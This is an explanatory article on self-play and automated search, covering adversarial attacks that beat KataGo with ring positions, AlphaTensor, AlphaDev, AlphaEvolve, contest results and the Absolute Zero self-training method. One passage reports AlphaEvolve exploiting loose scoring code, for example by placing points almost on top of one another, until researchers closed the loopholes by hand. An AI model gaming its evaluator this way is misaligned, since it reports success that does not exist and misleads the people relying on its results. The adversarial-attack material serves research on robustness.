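| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
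| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" was a new kind of mistake in which KataGo let the adversary capture two stones, apparently to set up a one-stone recapture that was illegal under the rule against repeating a position. Wu added examples of this and of the latest ring attack to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the gift adversary's win rate had fallen from 91% to zero and the ring adversary's from 65% to 3%. But Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which produced the May 2024 results in the table.

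The repairs did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 simulations instead of 512. Defending against any one known attack also took little computing. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. They also suggest training a varied population of players, as AlphaStar did, but did not test this.

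Their experiments don't settle what causes the weakness. Convolutional networks are not the sole cause, since the transformer failed too. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program explores little when its opponent chooses moves the same way it does. But all the vulnerable programs also relied on deep neural networks, and the researchers acknowledge that a much deeper transformer or a different design might do better.

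There appears to be no later published test of this kind. In May 2024 KataGo's developers started releasing larger networks. Tseng and colleagues did not attack these networks, so it is unclear how well the current program would resist a newly trained adversary.

### Why the guarantee did not apply

None of this contradicts the mathematics of zero-sum games. If x is KataGo's strategy with 4,096 simulations and y is the adversary's, then scoring a win as 1 and a loss as −1 gives

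f(y, x) = 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946.

A strategy's exploitability is the most that any opponent can gain against it on average. KataGo was not at equilibrium, where exploitability is 0, because its exploitability was at least 0.946 out of a possible 1.

Some versions of self-play provably converge to equilibrium, but they are idealised. In one, each new strategy must be the best possible reply to the average of all earlier ones. Nobody can compute a best reply in full-size Go. KataGo's training instead makes its network more accurate on positions from its own games by reducing the squared error (z − v)², averaged over those positions.

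Suppose one such position in a million contains a ring about to be captured, and the network predicts v = 0.98 for a player who goes on to lose, so z = −1. The squared error is 3.92, nearly the largest possible, but it adds only about 0.000004 to the average, so training does almost nothing to correct it.

Self-play is also unlikely to produce more of these positions by itself. To set the trap, one side has to give up much of the board to try to capture the ring. Both sides use the same network, and if that network evaluates the ring as safe, the search will reject the plan as a waste of moves. The mistake therefore helps keep the positions that would expose it out of the training data. The adversary avoided this problem because it had its own network, which learned from the results of games against KataGo.

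But lack of practice can't be the whole explanation. Wu and Tseng and colleagues gave KataGo plenty of rings to practise on, and it still lost to rings of a slightly different size or with different stones inside. These differences hardly matter to a human player. The networks seem to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule.

### Average strength and worst-case strength

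KataGo trained with an exact judge, so it earned no rewards for false passes like the one in the `median` example. It still failed badly on positions a beginner could handle. A perfect verifier for code would therefore remove false passes but would not ensure that a model was competent at tasks unlike those it had practised.

More training does not necessarily close the gap either. As Tseng and colleagues trained their transformer, it became stronger at ordinary Go but more vulnerable to the original adversary. The same happened with a smaller convolutional program they trained for comparison. Two runs are not many, but they show that a program's rating can rise even as it becomes easier to exploit.

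The weakness arguably matters little in practice, because rings are very uncommon in normal games. Many professionals and amateurs had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before they did. The repaired versions of KataGo also remained superhuman in ordinary play. KataGo still clearly shows that self-play can produce a program that beats people.

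Shin Jin-seo's victory in July 2026 fits this reply, because it seems not to have involved rings. Shin lost the first game badly even with the two-stone handicap. In the second, 羊城晚报 reports, Shin opened with a long standard sequence to leave KataGo less room to catch up, and won by 4.5 points. Shin won the third by 11.5 points, with no fierce fighting in the middle of the board, according to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*. Both accounts describe a player protecting a lead. The best human player needed a two-stone head start to win this way, whereas Pelrine could give a KataGo-based program nine stones and win by building a ring.

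The weakness matters more when an opponent can choose the positions. Rings are rare unless someone tries to make them, and an opponent in Go has good reason to try. Most people who ask a model for a program want it to work, so average performance may be a fair measure of the model's usefulness to them. But it is a poor guide to security, because an attacker can search the finished program for an input its author never considered.

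## AlphaDev, AlphaEvolve and programming contests

Some programming problems, such as multiplying two matrices or sorting five numbers, have a goal almost as definite as winning at Go. Correctness is clearly defined, and correct methods can be ranked by how few steps they take. DeepMind began applying AlphaZero to such problems in 2022. However, a sorting routine has no opponent, so these systems could not rely on playing against a copy of themselves to keep the difficulty right, as self-play does in games.

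### Matrix multiplication as a game for one player

The ordinary way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way that takes seven but needs more additions. His method also works when the entries are themselves matrices, so one can apply it repeatedly to multiply two N×N matrices in about N^2.81 steps instead of N^3. In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (2022), Fawzi, Balog and colleagues used AlphaTensor, a program based on AlphaZero, to look for more methods of this kind.

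They describe the task with a tensor, here a three-dimensional array of numbers. The two matrices have entries a₁ to a₄ and b₁ to b₄, and their product has entries c₁ to c₄. The array is 4×4×4, with a 1 at position (i, j, k) if aᵢbⱼ is part of cₖ and a 0 otherwise. For example, c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃, so there are 1s at (1, 1, 1) and (2, 3, 1). The array has eight 1s, one for each multiplication in the ordinary method.

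The game works like this:

- The state is the current tensor, which starts as the one for the chosen matrix sizes.
- A move is a choice of three lists of small whole numbers, u, v and w. It stands for a single multiplication: add up the a's as u directs, add up the b's as v directs, multiply the two sums, and add the result to the c's as w directs. The game then subtracts uᵢvⱼwₖ from every entry (i, j, k) of the tensor.
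- Each move costs a reward of −1, and the aim is to bring every entry to zero. If the player runs out of moves first, there is a further penalty based on an upper bound on how many more moves the remaining tensor needs.

A player who reaches zero in R moves has written the original tensor as a sum of R simple pieces. This sum is an algebraic identity, so the resulting algorithm is correct for all matrices and needs no testing on examples.

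The ordinary method clears one entry per move and scores −8. Strassen's method includes the product (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄), which it adds to both c₁ and c₄. Played as the first move, this removes two of the eight 1s but creates six entries of −1. The tensor now has 12 non-zero entries instead of eight, but six more moves can clear it, for a total score of −7. A player who always reduced the number of non-zero entries would never find this method, so playing well requires looking ahead.

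AlphaTensor uses the same main loop as AlphaZero. But most versions of its game offer more than 10^12 possible moves at each step, compared with a few hundred in Go, so the network proposes a sample of moves instead of rating them all. Fawzi and colleagues also trained it on practice problems with known answers. Splitting a tensor into simple pieces is hard, but adding up random pieces to make a tensor is easy, so they made tensors this way and trained the network to recover the pieces. Training on both these examples and the real game worked much better than training on either alone, even though the random tensors had different properties from the matrix multiplication tensors. A fixed random procedure generated the examples, so they did not get harder as AlphaTensor improved.

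Variety came from two other sources. A single network trained on every combination of matrix sizes up to five, and what it learned on one size helped on others. At the start of each game, the program also rewrote the tensor in a randomly chosen coordinate system, which changes the tensor's entries but not the number of moves needed to solve it.

AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's method and, for several matrix sizes, found algorithms that use fewer multiplications than any known before. It multiplied a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 one with 76 multiplications instead of 80. For 4×4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, it found an algorithm that uses 47 multiplications, while applying Strassen's method twice takes 49. By combining its discoveries, Fawzi and colleagues improved the record for more than 70 sizes, with dimensions up to 12. When they rewarded speed on a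 particular chip instead of fewer multiplications, AlphaTensor found algorithms that ran faster on that chip than human-designed ones.

Within days of the AlphaTensor paper's publication, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer used a conventional computer search to improve its record for 5×5 matrices modulo 2 from 96 multiplications to 95.

### Sorting a few numbers

AlphaDev applied the same idea to machine code. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023), it wrote routines that sort three, four or five numbers. Large sorting programs call such routines so often that saving even one instruction is worthwhile.

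In AlphaDev, the state consists of the program written so far and the contents of the processor's registers and memory after running it on a set of inputs. A move adds one assembly instruction, such as copying a value or comparing two of them. The reward combines correctness and speed. Correctness is measured by comparing the outputs with sorted lists, and speed is measured by either the number of instructions or the running time.

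AlphaDev therefore relied on tests, as in the `median` example, but here tests can cover every case. A routine that only compares and moves numbers behaves the same way on [2, 9, 5] as on [10, 70, 30], because the numbers are in the same relative order. Five numbers can be in only 541 different orders, counting ties, so a tester can check them all. This isn't possible for a function that must handle lists of any length.

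To sort three numbers, AlphaDev found a routine of 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version. For five numbers it found one of 42 instead of 46, and for four it matched the existing 28. The routine for three numbers is shorter because the human version computed the smallest of A, B and C after an earlier step had already ensured that B was no larger than C, so comparing A and B was enough. Engineers added the new routines to the standard C++ library of LLVM, a widely used compiler project. The new routines made sorting five numbers up to 70% faster, but sorting lists of more than 250,000 numbers only about 1.7% faster.

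Later work suggests that reinforcement learning was not essential. In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (2025), Marcel Ullrich and Sebastian Hack searched systematically through possible programs using heuristics designed for sorting. Their method was at least a hundred times faster than the alternatives they compared it with, including AlphaDev's approach.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev each needed a game built for one kind of problem. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, works on ordinary code. A language model proposes changes to a program, and an automatic evaluator decides which ones to keep. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which uses the system to speed up calculations on encrypted data, describes the loop:

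1. A person supplies instructions, a working program to start from, and an evaluator that gives any program a score.
2. The system picks some programs from its database and puts them in a prompt.
3. The language model suggests modified versions.
4. The system compiles and scores them, and adds only the best correct ones to the database.

Steps 2 to 4 then repeat. Keeping only the best program could leave the search stuck on small variations of one idea, so AlphaEvolve keeps several separate populations, or the best program of each of several types, such as short and long ones.

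AlphaEvolve's loop changes the programs but not the language model's weights, so it is search rather than training, and it isn't self-play in the sense used for AlphaZero. After a long run on one problem, the model is no better at the next one unless someone trains it on the results.

#### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) introduced AlphaEvolve and used it on the same problem as AlphaTensor. The language model edited a search procedure instead of proposing a multiplication method directly. The procedure starts with random numbers for all the u's, v's and w's and adjusts them gradually until the pieces add up to the right tensor. The evaluator ran each version from many random starting points, then scored both the fewest multiplications any run achieved and the fraction of runs that achieved that number. The fraction gave credit for progress even when the fewest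 multiplications stayed the same.

Gradual adjustment produces decimals that are only approximately right, and here a careless evaluator could go badly wrong. Take two different lists a and b, and the tensor

T = a⊗a⊗b + a⊗b⊗a + b⊗a⊗a,

where x⊗y⊗z is the array with entries xᵢyⱼzₖ. Nobody can write T exactly with fewer than three such pieces. But with two pieces one can form

(1/ε) · [(a + εb)⊗(a + εb)⊗(a + εb) − a⊗a⊗a],

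which differs from T only by terms multiplied by ε or ε². With ε at one billionth, an evaluator that tolerates errors of one millionth would accept two pieces and report a record that doesn't exist. Novikov and colleagues avoided this by rounding the numbers to whole or half values and checking that the result was exact. AlphaTensor had avoided it by allowing only whole numbers from the start.

AlphaEvolve's improved search procedure found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, using complex numbers. Soon afterwards, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic found a 48-multiplication version that needs no complex numbers.

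| Method | Multiplications for 4×4 | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64 | Any numbers |
| Strassen's, applied twice (1969) | 49 | Any numbers |
| AlphaTensor (2022) | 47 | Arithmetic modulo 2 |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | 48 | Complex numbers |
| Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) | 48 | Any numbers that can be halved |

AlphaTensor had found more than 14,000 different methods with 49 multiplications in standard arithmetic, but none with 48. One reason may be that people had chosen which moves it could make. It could use only whole numbers, such as those from −2 to 2. AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers and the later one uses halves, so more training could not have led AlphaTensor to either.

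The practical gain is modest. Used repeatedly on large matrices, 48 multiplications give about N^2.79 steps, compared with N^2.81 for Strassen's method.

Mathematicians who study the problem for its own sake ask how low the exponent can go, even if the method is useless for matrices of any realistic size. AI has made much more progress on that question. In October 2026 OpenAI released a method that takes n^(2.25 + ε) steps, for any ε above zero, with a proof in the proof checker Lean. The previous record exponent was about 2.37. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, lists this result among the solutions OpenAI's AI had found to 372 major open problems, under 10% of those it was given.

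#### The work of choosing a score

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to a wide range of mathematical problems, and again the user normally provides the evaluator. Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians involved, has described how the system exploited loose evaluators, for example by placing points almost on top of one another when the scoring code allowed for rounding errors. The researchers had to close such loopholes by hand.

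Even an accurate score can guide a search poorly, because the search needs partial credit for attempts on the way to a good solution, and it may not be obvious what deserves credit. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints in their own problems and working out which rewards best guided the system to valid solutions. The comparison with Go leaves this work out, because Go players had settled the scoring long before DeepMind started working on the game.

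Other groups have reproduced the method itself. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same type, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's results on five of nine benchmarks. The comparison used Google's published numbers, so the two systems may have had different computing budgets.

### Programming contests

Contest problems are also set by people and judged automatically, but contestants have not seen them before and have only a few hours to solve them. At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three students share one computer for five hours. A submission counts only if it passes every hidden test within the problem's time limit. Every entrant faces the same tests, which makes comparisons between people and AI systems unusually fair, though an incorrect program may occasionally pass.

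The 2025 finals, held in Baku in September, had 139 teams and 12 problems. The best team, from St Petersburg State University, solved 11. OpenAI reported that its models solved all 12 within the same five hours, and Google DeepMind reported that a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, which would have placed second among the teams. The AI systems were not official contestants.

OpenAI used GPT-5, which solved 11 of the problems, and an unreleased model, which solved the hardest one and chose which programs to submit. The first submission passed for 11 problems, and the other took nine submissions. Gemini solved a problem that no human team solved. The task was to set a network of ducts so that liquid fills a group of reservoirs as fast as possible, with infinitely many possible settings. Gemini gave each reservoir a priority, worked out the best setting for given priorities, and then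 searched efficiently for the right priorities.

These systems are general language models, trained first on human text and code and then by reinforcement learning, not by competing against each other. OpenAI said it had not trained its models specifically for the ICPC. The contest ranks entrants against one another, but rivals cannot make its 12 problems harder, so a contestant working alone would get the same score.

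A system that solves 12 out of 12 problems can't improve on that score, and only new or harder problems could distinguish it from a better one. Contests with open-ended scores leave more room for improvement. AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, holds some on optimisation problems such as route planning, where nobody expects to find the best possible answer and entrants compete for the highest score. In July 2025 an OpenAI model came second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak in the final of AtCoder's yearly championship for these problems. In December an agent from Sakana AI won one of the site's regular four-hour optimisation contests, against more than 800 people.

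### Two algorithms from autumn 2026

AI systems have since gone beyond contest problems to questions that had been open for decades. One concerns 3-SAT, in which each of n variables can be true or false. Each condition on a list gives required values for three variables, and at least one of the three must match. The task is to decide whether any assignment of values meets every condition. Trying every assignment takes about 2^n steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which says that for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

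OpenAI and Anthropic both released AI-generated refutations in late October 2026. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly

2^(O(n · log log n / √log n)) steps.

The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c. But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. Even if the constant hidden in the O were 1, the exponent would not fall to half of n until n reached 2^256, or about 10^77 variables.

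The actual algorithm is even less practical. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that could fit in a computer. Fortnow expects that no version of it will ever beat the solvers people already use (*Another Step Towards Optiland*, Computational Complexity, 2026). The result is a major advance by the measure theorists chose, which is how running time grows as n goes to infinity, but it doesn't reduce running time on real inputs.

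According to the provenance statement in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with "no human input", while producing 14 million tokens of output. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The statement does not describe the model's training, so it gives no reason to credit self-play.

OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the work of understanding and checking its result, and Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. They were unpaid and signed no confidentiality agreements, according to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, and the group prepared a clearer one before publication. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". Both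 companies' results have Lean proofs, which settle whether each step is valid, but a person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the intended one. Szeider checked OpenAI's statement and found it correct, though for a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

The other problem is to find a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a deterministic algorithm whose running time is proportional to the size of the network. According to Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they say the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and that they verified, simplified and clarified the work. Their account doesn't mention self-play either.

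Nobody can improve on this running time by more than a constant factor, because an algorithm has to look at every link in case one it skipped was the cheapest. The practical gain is again small, because an algorithm that Bernard Chazelle published in 2000 was already slower than linear by a factor of less than five for any network one could store.

### Progress without an opponent

A program learning Go needs an opponent, but a program searching for matrix multiplication methods can score each one by counting its multiplications, and a method with 48 is better than one with 49. The program can therefore measure its progress by comparing new attempts with old ones. The ranking also can't form a cycle, as it does in rock-paper-scissors, because if method A needs fewer multiplications than B, and B fewer than C, then A needs fewer than C.

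The drawback is that the problem never gets harder. Shmuel Winograd proved in 1971 that multiplying 2×2 matrices takes at least seven multiplications. Once AlphaTensor finds Strassen's method in every game of that size, it always scores −7 and has nothing more to learn from those games. Larger sizes take longer to exhaust, but each also has a minimum. The exponent for very large matrices can't go below 2, since writing down the answer takes n² steps. Some of these limits are known exactly, unlike perfect play in Go, and AI systems have already reached a few of them.

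A search can also stall well before the optimum without anyone being able to tell. Nobody knows the fewest multiplications needed even for 3×3 matrices. If a system's best count stays the same for a month, it may have found the minimum, or its moves may exclude a better answer. AlphaTensor, for example, used only whole-number coefficients, which excluded the known 48-multiplication methods for 4×4 matrices.

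Progress across many problems has no such obvious limit, and the results of 2026 show how fast it can be. But in each case people had supplied the problem and a way to recognise a solution. The exponential time hypothesis, for example, had been stated precisely since 1999, and a community already cared about the answer. Most software has no known best version and no single number to minimise, and a programmer's next task usually comes from somebody who wants something new.

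## Absolute Zero, a model that sets its own coding exercises

People chose the problems for AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and AlphaEvolve. *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better* (Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai, 2022) tested whether a language model could write its own problems and improve by solving them.

### Puzzles a model wrote for itself

The exercises were programming puzzles. A puzzle is a short Python function that checks an answer, and a solution is a second function that returns an answer the first accepts. Codex, an early coding model from OpenAI, wrote a puzzle whose check was `c + 50000 == 174653`, and a solution that returned `174653 - 50000`. Another of its puzzles required a palindrome containing exactly 4,600 copies each of "Hello", "there" and "you!". Running the check shows whether an answer is right, so a model can set a puzzle without knowing how to solve it.

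The training loop had four steps:

1. A prompt showed the model a random selection from 155 human-written puzzles, without solutions, and the model continued the list with new ones.
2. A filter removed puzzles that didn't run or had trivial answers, such as a whole number between −10 and 100.
3. The model made 128 attempts at each remaining puzzle, and a Python interpreter kept the correct solutions that finished within a second.
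4. The researchers trained the model on the puzzles and up to eight of the shortest solutions to each.

They tested the loop on GPT-Neo, a small open model. The table shows the share of 228 unseen human-written puzzles that the largest version of GPT-Neo solved within 100 attempts after training on different datasets.

| Training data | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5% |
| Human-written puzzles with 635 checked solutions | 10.5% |
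| 1 million checked pairs from the smallest GPT-Neo | 15.4% |
| 1 million checked pairs of its own | 20.6% |
| 1 million unchecked pairs from Codex | 21.5% |
| 1 million checked pairs from Codex | 38.2% |

The model nearly tripled its score by practicing on its own puzzles. The last two rows show that Codex's data were far more useful after the interpreter had removed the wrong solutions.

Haluptzok and colleagues stopped after two rounds. The second had improved the scores only modestly, and generating the data was expensive. Nothing in the loop made the puzzles harder as the model improved, and the researchers asked for puzzles like the human-written ones because the test puzzles were of the same kind. Microsoft Research's *AI self-play for algorithm design* acknowledges that each puzzle checks a single input, so a solution may work only for that input.

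### Programs, inputs and outputs

Absolute Zero, which Zhao and colleagues released in 2025, trains the model to set exercises as well as to solve them. Each exercise consists of a program p, an input i and the output o = p(i). The model writes the program and the input, and Python computes the output. The system then hides one of the three parts, which gives three kinds of task:

- **Deduction:** the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
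- **Abduction:** the solver sees the program and the output, and finds an input that produces it.
- **Induction:** the solver sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer sees six earlier exercises and is prompted to write a different one. The new exercise is valid if its program runs in Python without errors, returns a value, avoids certain modules (such as those for dates and random numbers) and gives the same output when run twice. For induction, the proposer receives an existing program and writes new inputs and a description. The solver sees only half of the input-output pairs, but its program must give the correct output for all of them.

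Nobody has to write tests for these tasks, because running the program supplies the answer. In deduction, this check is as exact as the rules of Go. But people don't usually need a coding model to predict what a short program returns, so the practice is useful only if it improves other skills.

### One exercise of each kind

Suppose the model proposes this program with the input `[3, 1, 2]`:

```python
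def f(xs):
    total = 0
    for x in sorted(xs):
        total = 2 * total + x
    return total
```

The sorted list is 1, 2, 3, so the total goes from 0 to 1, then 4, then 11. In the deduction task, the solver has to work out the answer 11 without running the program.

In the abduction task, the solver sees the program and the output 11. Python accepts any input that produces this output. The original input is therefore correct, but so is `[11]`, because the program returns the only number in a one-number list. A solver that spots this shortcut can answer every abduction task about this program without following the loop.

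Suppose an induction task shows the solver that `[1, 2, 3]` gives 11, `[5]` gives 5 and `[1, 1]` gives 3, and describes the program as combining the numbers by repeated doubling and adding. A program that omits the required sorting step fits all three pairs, because these lists are already in order. It fails on the hidden pair `[3, 1, 2]`, where it returns 16 instead of 11. If the hidden lists had also been in order, the wrong program would have earned full reward. Induction tasks can therefore produce false passes, as the tests for `median` can.

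### The proposer's reward

The solver attempts each new task eight times. If s is the fraction of correct attempts, the proposer's reward is

r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1.

If the solver got the deduction task above right in six of eight attempts, the proposer would earn 0.25. It would earn nothing for the abduction task if all eight attempts found the shortcut, and 0.875 for the induction task if only one of eight succeeded.

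Zhao and colleagues say that this rewards tasks of moderate difficulty the most, although the formula gives the highest reward to a task that the solver gets right only once. Both descriptions make sense once we allow for chance. Suppose the solver has probability q of solving a task on each attempt. The average of 1 − s is 1 − q, but with probability (1 − q)⁸ all eight attempts fail and the reward is 0 instead of 1. The proposer's expected reward is therefore

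1 − q − (1 − q)⁸.

The expected reward is 0.29 for a task with q = 0.05, because the solver will probably fail every time, and 0.50 for one with q = 0.5. It is highest, about 0.65, near q = 0.26, so the reward favours tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time.

The solver's own rewards vary most when q is one half. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi tested a reward that peaks at that level, 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, and the final validation accuracy was 2% lower than with the original reward.

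A single network plays both roles. A correct solution earns 1, a wrong answer in the right format −0.5, and a badly formatted answer −1. Average rewards differ between the two roles and the three kinds of task, so the algorithm normalises each reward r to (r − μ)/σ before training on it, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of rewards for the same role and kind of task. Otherwise the network might learn mostly from some kinds of task being easier than others.

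### Results

Zhao and colleagues trained several models from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 family and one from Meta's Llama family. They tested the models on three coding benchmarks (HumanEval+, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench) and six sets of mathematics problems.

| Starting model | Coding, before and after | Mathematics, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion weights | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
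| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

The model's exercises all involved code, but the Qwen models improved most in mathematics. Coding scores rose by three to five points, and the change varied by benchmark. The general 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is not in the table, rose from 21.7 to 35.2 on LiveCodeBench but fell from 78.0 to 70.7 on HumanEval+, which tests short functions.

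The 7-billion-weight Coder model scored 1.8 points higher overall than the best model of its size trained on human-curated tasks, and 0.3 points higher in coding. These results show that self-set tasks can be about as good as human-curated ones, at least at this scale. The models started from several different versions of Qwen2.5, so such small margins don't show that self-set tasks are better.

### What "zero data" leaves out

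Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example exercise, the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. They say the base model could have started without it. People also wrote the proposer's instructions, which suggest using trees, heaps, dynamic programming and other standard computer science course material.

Most of the human contribution to Absolute Zero was the text and code the base model had already trained on. Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion weights scored 80.5 on HumanEval+ before self-play and 83.5 afterwards. A network with random weights would almost never produce a valid program in the required format, so it would have almost no rewards to learn from.

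Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5, which used ordinary post-training, scores 56.3 in coding and 37.0 in mathematics. Absolute Zero brought the same base model to 55.2 and 38.4. It used far less curated material, but the result was about level with what other methods had already achieved.

Chae and colleagues tested whether self-play had taught the models to solve new problems or had mainly made existing abilities more reliable. They gave base models and models trained with Absolute Zero up to 512 attempts at each coding problem and up to 2,048 at each problem from two mathematics competitions. The trained models did better with few attempts, but with many attempts the base models had a slight lead that was not statistically significant.

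Both results can occur together. Suppose a base model has a 30% chance of solving problem A on each attempt and a 1% chance of solving problem B. Training changes these to 90% and 0.1%. With one attempt at each, the expected share of problems solved rises from about 16% to 45%. With 500 attempts at each, it falls from over 99% to about 70%, because the trained model often never solves B. Training has made the model much more useful to someone who asks once, without enabling it to solve any problem the base model couldn't.

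Chae and colleagues go further and argue that a self-play model cannot give any probability to solutions outside the base model's range. Taken literally, this rules out very little, because a language model normally gives every sequence of tokens some tiny probability. In practice, though, training can't reinforce a solution that never appears in the limited number of attempts the model makes. Training on easier exercises first might get round this by making the necessary steps more likely, but the many-attempt results show no sign that this happened on a large scale.

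### Training only the solver

Absolute Zero's main addition was a proposer that learns, so we would like to know how much that learning contributes. Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the system in turn, using the 7-billion-weight general model:

| Version | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 55.2 | 38.4 |
| Proposer receives no training | 54.8 | 36.0 |
| Proposer sees no earlier exercises | 54.4 | 33.1 |
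| No induction tasks | 54.2 | 33.3 |
| Deduction tasks only | 54.6 | 32.0 |

Training the proposer added only 0.4 points in coding. Showing it earlier exercises, so it could avoid repeating them, helped more, as did using all three kinds of task.

*CompassPlay* (2026) includes a similar comparison on the 7-billion-weight Coder model. In its solver-only version, the model still sets its own exercises but earns no reward for setting good ones. Two of the coding benchmarks require the model to give a program's input or output, which is close to what it practises.

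| Version | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Solver only (one run) | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Absolute Zero's reward (average of three runs) | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| CompassPlay's reward (average of three runs) | 58.4 | 50.4 |

The solver-only version gained 8.4 points in coding, compared with 10.3 for Absolute Zero, and slightly more than Absolute Zero in mathematics. One run is weak evidence for a small difference, but both comparisons suggest that most of the improvement doesn't come from the proposer's reward. Self-set exercises may still be important, since the solver-only model used them too.

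CompassPlay's own reward measures whether an exercise would teach something useful. Two exercises can have the same solve rate even though one practises a valuable skill and the other an obscure trick. Let g be the gradient of the solver's loss on a new exercise, and let g_ref be the gradient on a set of reference problems. A small training step of size η on the exercise changes the weights by −ηg and reduces the reference loss by about

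η ⟨g, g_ref⟩,

where ⟨g, g_ref⟩ is the inner product. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which ignores their lengths. It is close to 1 when practice on the exercise would also help with the reference problems.

The reference problems were 32 human-written mathematics problems with solutions, so the method no longer uses "zero data", but it has a small reference that the model didn't generate. It also takes longer, at about 95 GPU-hours a run compared with 71. At 69 GPU-hours, it led Absolute Zero's reward by about one point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics, so some of its advantage in the table came from extra computing.

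An independent reproduction of Absolute Zero did not establish whether the proposer's exercises help. Lucy Wingard, Gareth Tan and Lily Li spent about five days on it as a course project. They used a model with 3 billion weights and replaced general Python programs with one family of problems in modular arithmetic. Accuracy on unseen problems rose by about 10 percentage points over 200 rounds. But the proposer could not format its exercises properly until about round 180, and whenever it failed, the system used exercises prepared in advance. Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed collection of exercises. Accuracy dropped around the time the proposer's formatting became correct, and the project ended too soon to show whether it would recover.

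Wingard also points to research in which Qwen models improved even with spurious rewards. If Qwen responds to almost any reinforcement learning, gains on Qwen are weak evidence for a particular method. Zhao and colleagues also tested Llama, which improved by only about three points in each subject. A method that trained Llama on human-collected mathematics problems improved it slightly more.

### Why the gains run out

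After about 200 training steps, Absolute Zero's 3-billion-parameter model stopped improving on the kinds of task it practised, while the larger models continued to improve. Starting with a collection of exercises from programming sites, instead of the model's own, gave higher coding scores at first, but scores reached roughly the same limit with either set.

R-Zero, another 2025 system in which a proposer and a solver train together, has had more serious trouble. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a case where performance peaked early and then declined. R-Zero treats the majority answer among the solver's attempts as correct, so if most attempts make the same mistake, training reinforces it. Absolute Zero avoids this problem because Python computes the answers.

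A proposer can also repeat itself. In a theorem-proving experiment with CompassPlay's reward, the proposer saw its reference theorem, and by round 75, 96% of the eligible new theorems were close copies of it. Many differed only in variable names. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty brought the share of copies below 0.5%. Copies are easy to detect, but a proposer might also produce exercises that look different and train the same skill, which comparing the text would miss.

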